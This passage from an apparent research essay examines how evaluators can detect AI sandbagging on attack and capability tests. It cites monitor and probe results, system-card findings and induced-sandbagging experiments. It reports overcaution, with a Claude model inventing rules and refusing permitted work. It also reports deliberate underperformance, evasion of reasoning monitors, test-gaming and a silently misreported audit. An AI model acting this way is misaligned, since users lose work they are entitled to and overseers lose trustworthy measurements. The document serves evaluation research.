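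A separate score would measure elicitation. If a locked model succeeds in 6% of runs without its password and 40% with it, and the team's best attack policy succeeds in 30%, the team has recovered 24 of the 34 percentage points the password adds, or 71%. The score could exceed 100%, because the password may not bring out everything the model can do. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* suggests defining a model's true ability as what it could bring out in itself once deployed, but acknowledges this is hard to measure.

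After each round, the red team would learn which signals had exposed its models and train new models, and the referee would check again that they sandbag. The eliciting team would get new environments with different quirks. Human teams could play only a few rounds, so automated investigators would have to supply most of the data. The error rates would apply to those investigators, and people using the same detectors might do better or worse.

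Checking 80 locked models with 50 runs in each of the two conditions would cost $80,000 before the eliciting team began, at the $10 per run that AISI reported for long cyber tasks. It would therefore make sense to start with short tasks and add a few long ones once the rules work.

### Sandbagging that nobody trained

The game could estimate how often a detector catches planted sandbagging, but a model that came to sandbag without being trained to do so might behave differently. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish a conditioned response from deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks others believe. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet when it only wants to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues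 suspect that password-locked models similarly respond to a cue without trying to make anyone believe anything.

The organisers could test this by changing what a model is told about the consequences of its score. A model that underperforms to avoid stricter safeguards should have less reason to do so if the safeguards are already final. A locked model would probably still underperform, and that result would show that the game contained the simpler kind of sandbagging.

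Asking a model to play a hostile AI also makes its deception harder to label. Smith and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is being strategically deceptive. In the proposed game, even an honest model has to deceive the monitor, so the labels must indicate only whether the model is deceiving the eliciting team.

Building models with verified beliefs would help. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models that acknowledge a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it when asked. Some of these models do badly on mathematics questions in English but perform normally in other languages.

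Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. Their median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.81 to 0.85 on the models told to lie but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these, where 0.50 is chance. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning still scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to verify the models' beliefs, which favoured the judge. They point out that proving a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A game can therefore include only deliberate sandbaggers that someone can already expose, and it cannot measure how well a detector would work on the others.

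A poor result would not be conclusive either. Smith and colleagues note that strategic deception and conditioned responses may have little in common inside a model, so a detector that misses locked models might still catch one that withholds an attack on purpose. Taylor and colleagues suggest training future test models on synthetic documents, which are invented texts that describe a situation as if it were real. These could give a model a reason to hold back and leave it to work out when and how, which would bring the game closer to the sandbagging developers fear. But this training sometimes fails to implant the intended belief, so the organisers would have to check each model before labelling it.

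## What has been observed in models not trained to underperform

Researchers can test whether a detector works on models trained to underperform, but these tests don't show how often other models deliberately underperform. Evidence on that question comes from searches of real test runs and from experiments in which researchers gave a model a reason to fail or told it to.

### A search through 2,700 past runs

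Bloom and Cooney report that UK AI Security Institute staff used Claude Sonnet 4 to review the institute's records of 2,700 agentic test runs from January to March 2025, which covered many models and tasks. Claude looked for deliberate underperformance, awareness of being tested, and refusals, since a refusal might mask sandbagging. People then read the runs it flagged.

| Behaviour | Runs flagged | Confirmed on reading |
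|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 12 | 0 |
| Evaluation awareness | 17 | 2 |
| Refusal | 16 | 3 |

In one case of evaluation awareness, a model kept failing to connect to a virtual machine it had set up. It explored its environment, found the code that simulated the web and realised it was in a test. It then started searching the files for the answer, trying to raise its score rather than underperform.

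The staff had first tested the monitor on about 100 transcripts from models told to refuse, show awareness or underperform, and it caught 84% of the sandbagging. But the models told to underperform were also told to leave notes about the flaws they were adding, so the monitor may do much worse on a model that leaves no such notes. The Institute thinks it unlikely that sandbagging went undetected in its past runs but cannot rule it out.

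### A larger model and a harder task

The Institute had also tested its detectors on models told to sandbag. With Llama-3.1-8B and mostly multiple-choice questions, a deception probe did very well. A monitor that read the model's reasoning did worse, especially on tests where the model normally scored low.

The reading monitor and the probe both did worse when the Institute moved to Llama-3.3-70B and 78 capture-the-flag exercises. The instruction to sandbag cut the model's success rate from 46% to 26%. The reading monitor's AUC was only 0.74, although nobody had told the model to be subtle. The probe still separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of up to 0.99. With a threshold set on ordinary conversations, however, it caught 15 of the 17 cases of sandbagging (88%), which is a small sample.

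Long tasks give a model more ways to fail on purpose without looking suspicious, and honest failures can look deliberate, as when a model cannot decode a flag and submits a guess. The probe also reacted when an honest model, after many failed attempts, wrote code that it probably knew was wrong. An honest attacker that runs out of ideas may well do the same. Task difficulty was not the only problem, because even on simple questions, the probe scores for honest and sandbagged answers were much closer together for the larger model than for the smaller one.

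### Models that read about the consequences

Some models underperform after reading a warning that a high score would have harmful consequences for them, as Mistral Large did in the noise experiments by Tice and colleagues. Chaudhary (2026) reports in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* that earlier researchers had induced frontier models to sandbag with such warnings, typically using fixed, hand-written prompts. Chaudhary instead had another AI model repeatedly rewrite the warning to make it more effective.

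The models worked in a simulated file system that held the questions and a document about the test. In the control condition, the document warned that a low score would lead the developers to remove the model's knowledge; in the other conditions, it gave this warning about a high score. The plain version of the high-score warning changed accuracy by less than five percentage points in every case. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with the rewritten version.

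| Model | Arithmetic | Word problems | Science and technology questions | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.3 | 77.2 | 23.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.8 | 53.3 | 13.7 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.8 | 72.8 | 40.2 | 86.6 |

Only some models' results supported Chaudhary's conclusion that writing code naturally resists sandbagging. Claude's score hardly changed, while Llama failed every problem. GPT-4o-mini often planned a bug but then submitted correct code. These mixed results make it hard to draw any conclusion about attack tasks.

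Chaudhary also examined 2,419 answers that GPT-4o-mini and Llama got wrong after the rewritten warning but right in the control condition. In 99.3% of them, the written reasoning showed signs of sandbagging, and replacing it with the reasoning from the control condition restored the correct answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the sandbagging reasoning caused the mistakes, because the control reasoning generally led to the correct answer and might have restored it whatever the cause. Only three of the answers had no detected sign of sandbagging in their reasoning, which is little support for the claim in the study's abstract that models also sandbag without leaving any trace there.

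It is less clear that the models formed an intent of their own, because at least one rewritten warning included an order not to exceed 10% accuracy. Chaudhary argues that the models were not merely obeying, partly because the plain warning also gave a threshold and had little effect. But the plain warning only described a consequence, and models may respond more strongly to an order.

### Automated researchers told to do badly

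In 2025, Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* tested deliberate underperformance on longer work. The researchers gave Claude models 16 machine-learning tasks and told them to do badly without arousing suspicion. A weaker model then read each transcript and rated how suspicious it looked.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not lower its performance much without looking suspicious unless the prompt included an example of successful sandbagging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do so without an example. When given one, it performed about as well as an honest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and looked no more suspicious, which hid its improvement over the earlier model. Anthropic was not yet worried because people reading the work would have noticed the sandbagging, though an eliciting team that looked only at the scores might not.

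In the same study, when an imperfect monitor picked the least suspicious of five attempts, it chose an honest one roughly 1.5 to 3 times as often as chance would. Training on those choices might therefore discourage sandbagging, at least when models sandbag only because they were instructed to.

### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (24 July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model, reports a search for sandbagging in 850 transcripts. Of these, 500 came from chemical and biological tests on a version without safeguards, 200 from cyber tests on the final model, and 150 from AI research tasks on a near-final version. An AI grader marked 18 as at least slightly strange or suggestive of sandbagging. Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

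In 16 of the 18 cases, the model found a way to score more points but decided that using it would game the test or go against its purpose. It deliberately scored lower than it could, though apparently out of honesty. This behavior could still make a control evaluation less reliable. If a model ignores a flaw in the simulation because exploiting it seems like cheating, and the real system has the same flaw, the developer will miss a working attack.

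The cyber tests are the closest of these to attack tasks, but the search did not cover the runs in which researchers told Opus 5 to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 5 succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time on one set of these tasks, SHADE-Arena, when the monitor could read its reasoning, and less than 1% of the time on another, LinuxArena. It completed LinuxArena's side tasks more often than other recent Opus models did, but the monitor caught nearly all of those attempts. An attacker that was deliberately careless would produce the same pattern. It would also have a motive, because Anthropic says it could no longer trust its other evidence about a model's behaviour if the model were too good at these tasks.

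OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) shows that monitors reading a model's reasoning can miss sandbagging when researchers tell the model to hide it. The tests used coding tasks and questions about hazardous knowledge, so they don't show how often monitors would miss a deliberately weak attack. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions.

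Astra's reasoning is also less informative than its predecessor's. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which is sometimes empty. The UK AI Security Institute could generally follow what Astra wrote, but found it compressed and increasingly full of unclear phrases. Outside testers may see even less. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries the Institute should have received were missing.

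Astra can also reason more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing anything down. The Institute estimated that, in this condition, Astra has a 50% chance of solving competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gain may come from problems Astra saw in training. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so a plan that needs long deliberation should still leave a written trace. Choosing the worse of two obvious attacks may take too little deliberation to leave one.

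### Suspecting a test without saying so

Recent models' outputs often include suspicions that they are being tested. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, such suspicions appeared in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these suspicions appeared more often in two Claude models released in November than in any other recent Claude model.

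A model may also think about its evaluators without mentioning them. Anthropic used a tool to translate Opus 5's internal activity during an expense audit into short descriptions. The model noticed that it might be counting one receipt twice and wrote in its reasoning that it would point this out. The tool's descriptions referred to a grader who probably wouldn't care, although neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one. The final report counted the receipt twice without comment. The translation may be inaccurate, and the activity came from an earlier version of the model, but the example suggests why reading the reasoning may not be enough.

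In attack tasks, the request already suggests a test, so it matters more whether the model expects the result to affect its own future. The model may not write down that expectation either.

### Refusing, half trying and holding back

When an attack request conflicts with a model's preferences, its score can drop because it refuses, makes a poor attempt, or sandbags, which means withholding its best attack while pretending to try.

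| Behaviour | Typical sign | What should raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines all or part of the task | Using a version without safety training |
| Half-hearted compliance | It stops early or obeys limits nobody set | Clearer permission, or a prompt to continue |
| Sandbagging | It presents a weak attack as its best | Changing what a strong result would mean for the model |

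Counting only outright refusals can miss most of a model's reluctance to help. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 5 to help with AI safety research, the model never refused outright but partly refused 11.1% of the time. Testers usually address this by using a version of the model with reduced safety training, as Anthropic did for an influence-campaign test described in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026).

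A model can do half-hearted work without intending to mislead. On 28 November 2026, Anthropic responded to complaints that Claude was sabotaging its users' work. The Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed excessive caution. During long tasks, Claude sometimes made up rules and followed them so strictly that it refused to do things it was allowed to do. In tests on open-ended research, Claude Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. Better instructions and supporting software could reduce these early stops, so a team trying to elicit a model's full capabilities should try them before suspecting deliberate underperformance.

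The cause of apparent underperformance may lie outside the model. According to the same report, Anthropic secretly limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models for the first two days after its release in June 2026. Possible methods included altering users' prompts and steering the model's internal activity. The company estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, and it has since called the secrecy a mistake. An outside team testing Fable 5 on these development tasks could have mistaken the limits for sandbagging.

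Working in secret is also harder than working openly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some mathematics problems when it had to solve them covertly alongside a coding task, although it could usually solve them as ordinary questions. A model that easily finds a software flaw but fails to exploit it while being monitored may have the same trouble.

OpenAI estimates an upper bound on a model's ability in biological tests by counting refusals as successes. On one set of questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. Suppose a model succeeds in three of fifty attack runs and refuses in ten. Counting the refusals as successes raises its success rate from 6% to 26%. If another twelve runs were feeble attempts, counting those too would raise it to 50%. That 50% is an upper bound only if the model was really trying in the remaining 25 runs.

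To distinguish sandbagging from reluctance to do harm, the team could vary how harmful the scenario sounds separately from what a strong result would mean for the model. Reluctance should mostly depend on how harmful the scenario sounds. If success falls from 20% to 6% only when the prompt says a strong attack will lead to tighter safeguards, sandbagging becomes more plausible. With fifty runs of each version, that drop would still be only suggestive (Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.07).

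### How much a clean record rules out

The Institute found no sandbagging in 2,700 runs, but how reassuring that is depends on what share of sandbagged runs its monitor would have caught. If that share is *d*, and the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of sandbagging is

(1 − 0.05^(1/2700)) / *d*.

| Share of sandbagged runs that the monitor catches | Upper limit on the rate of sandbagging |
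|---|---|
| 84% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 0.22% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 5.5% |

The first row uses the rate from the Institute's check, in which models left notes about what they were doing. In the last row, about 150 of the runs could have involved sandbagging, which is enough for a model to hold back every time it faced one dangerous task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among other limitations, that models' covert abilities may be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than the company believes.

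Finding no signs of sandbagging is better evidence that a model isn't sandbagging when the model has had many chances to reveal its full ability by accident. A sandbagging model that accidentally used its full ability in 5% of its attempts would have a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts. A team that keeps the best attack from many attempts might then obtain a strong one without detecting the sandbagging.

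The Institute's runs date from early 2025, and the results may not hold for other models. A monitor that could follow those models' reasoning may be much less effective on a model that writes little. Before relying on a monitor's finding of no sandbagging, a team should therefore tell the same model to sandbag on the same attack task and see how often the monitor notices. If the monitor misses most of those cases, finding no sandbagging in more transcripts adds little evidence that the model is trying its best.
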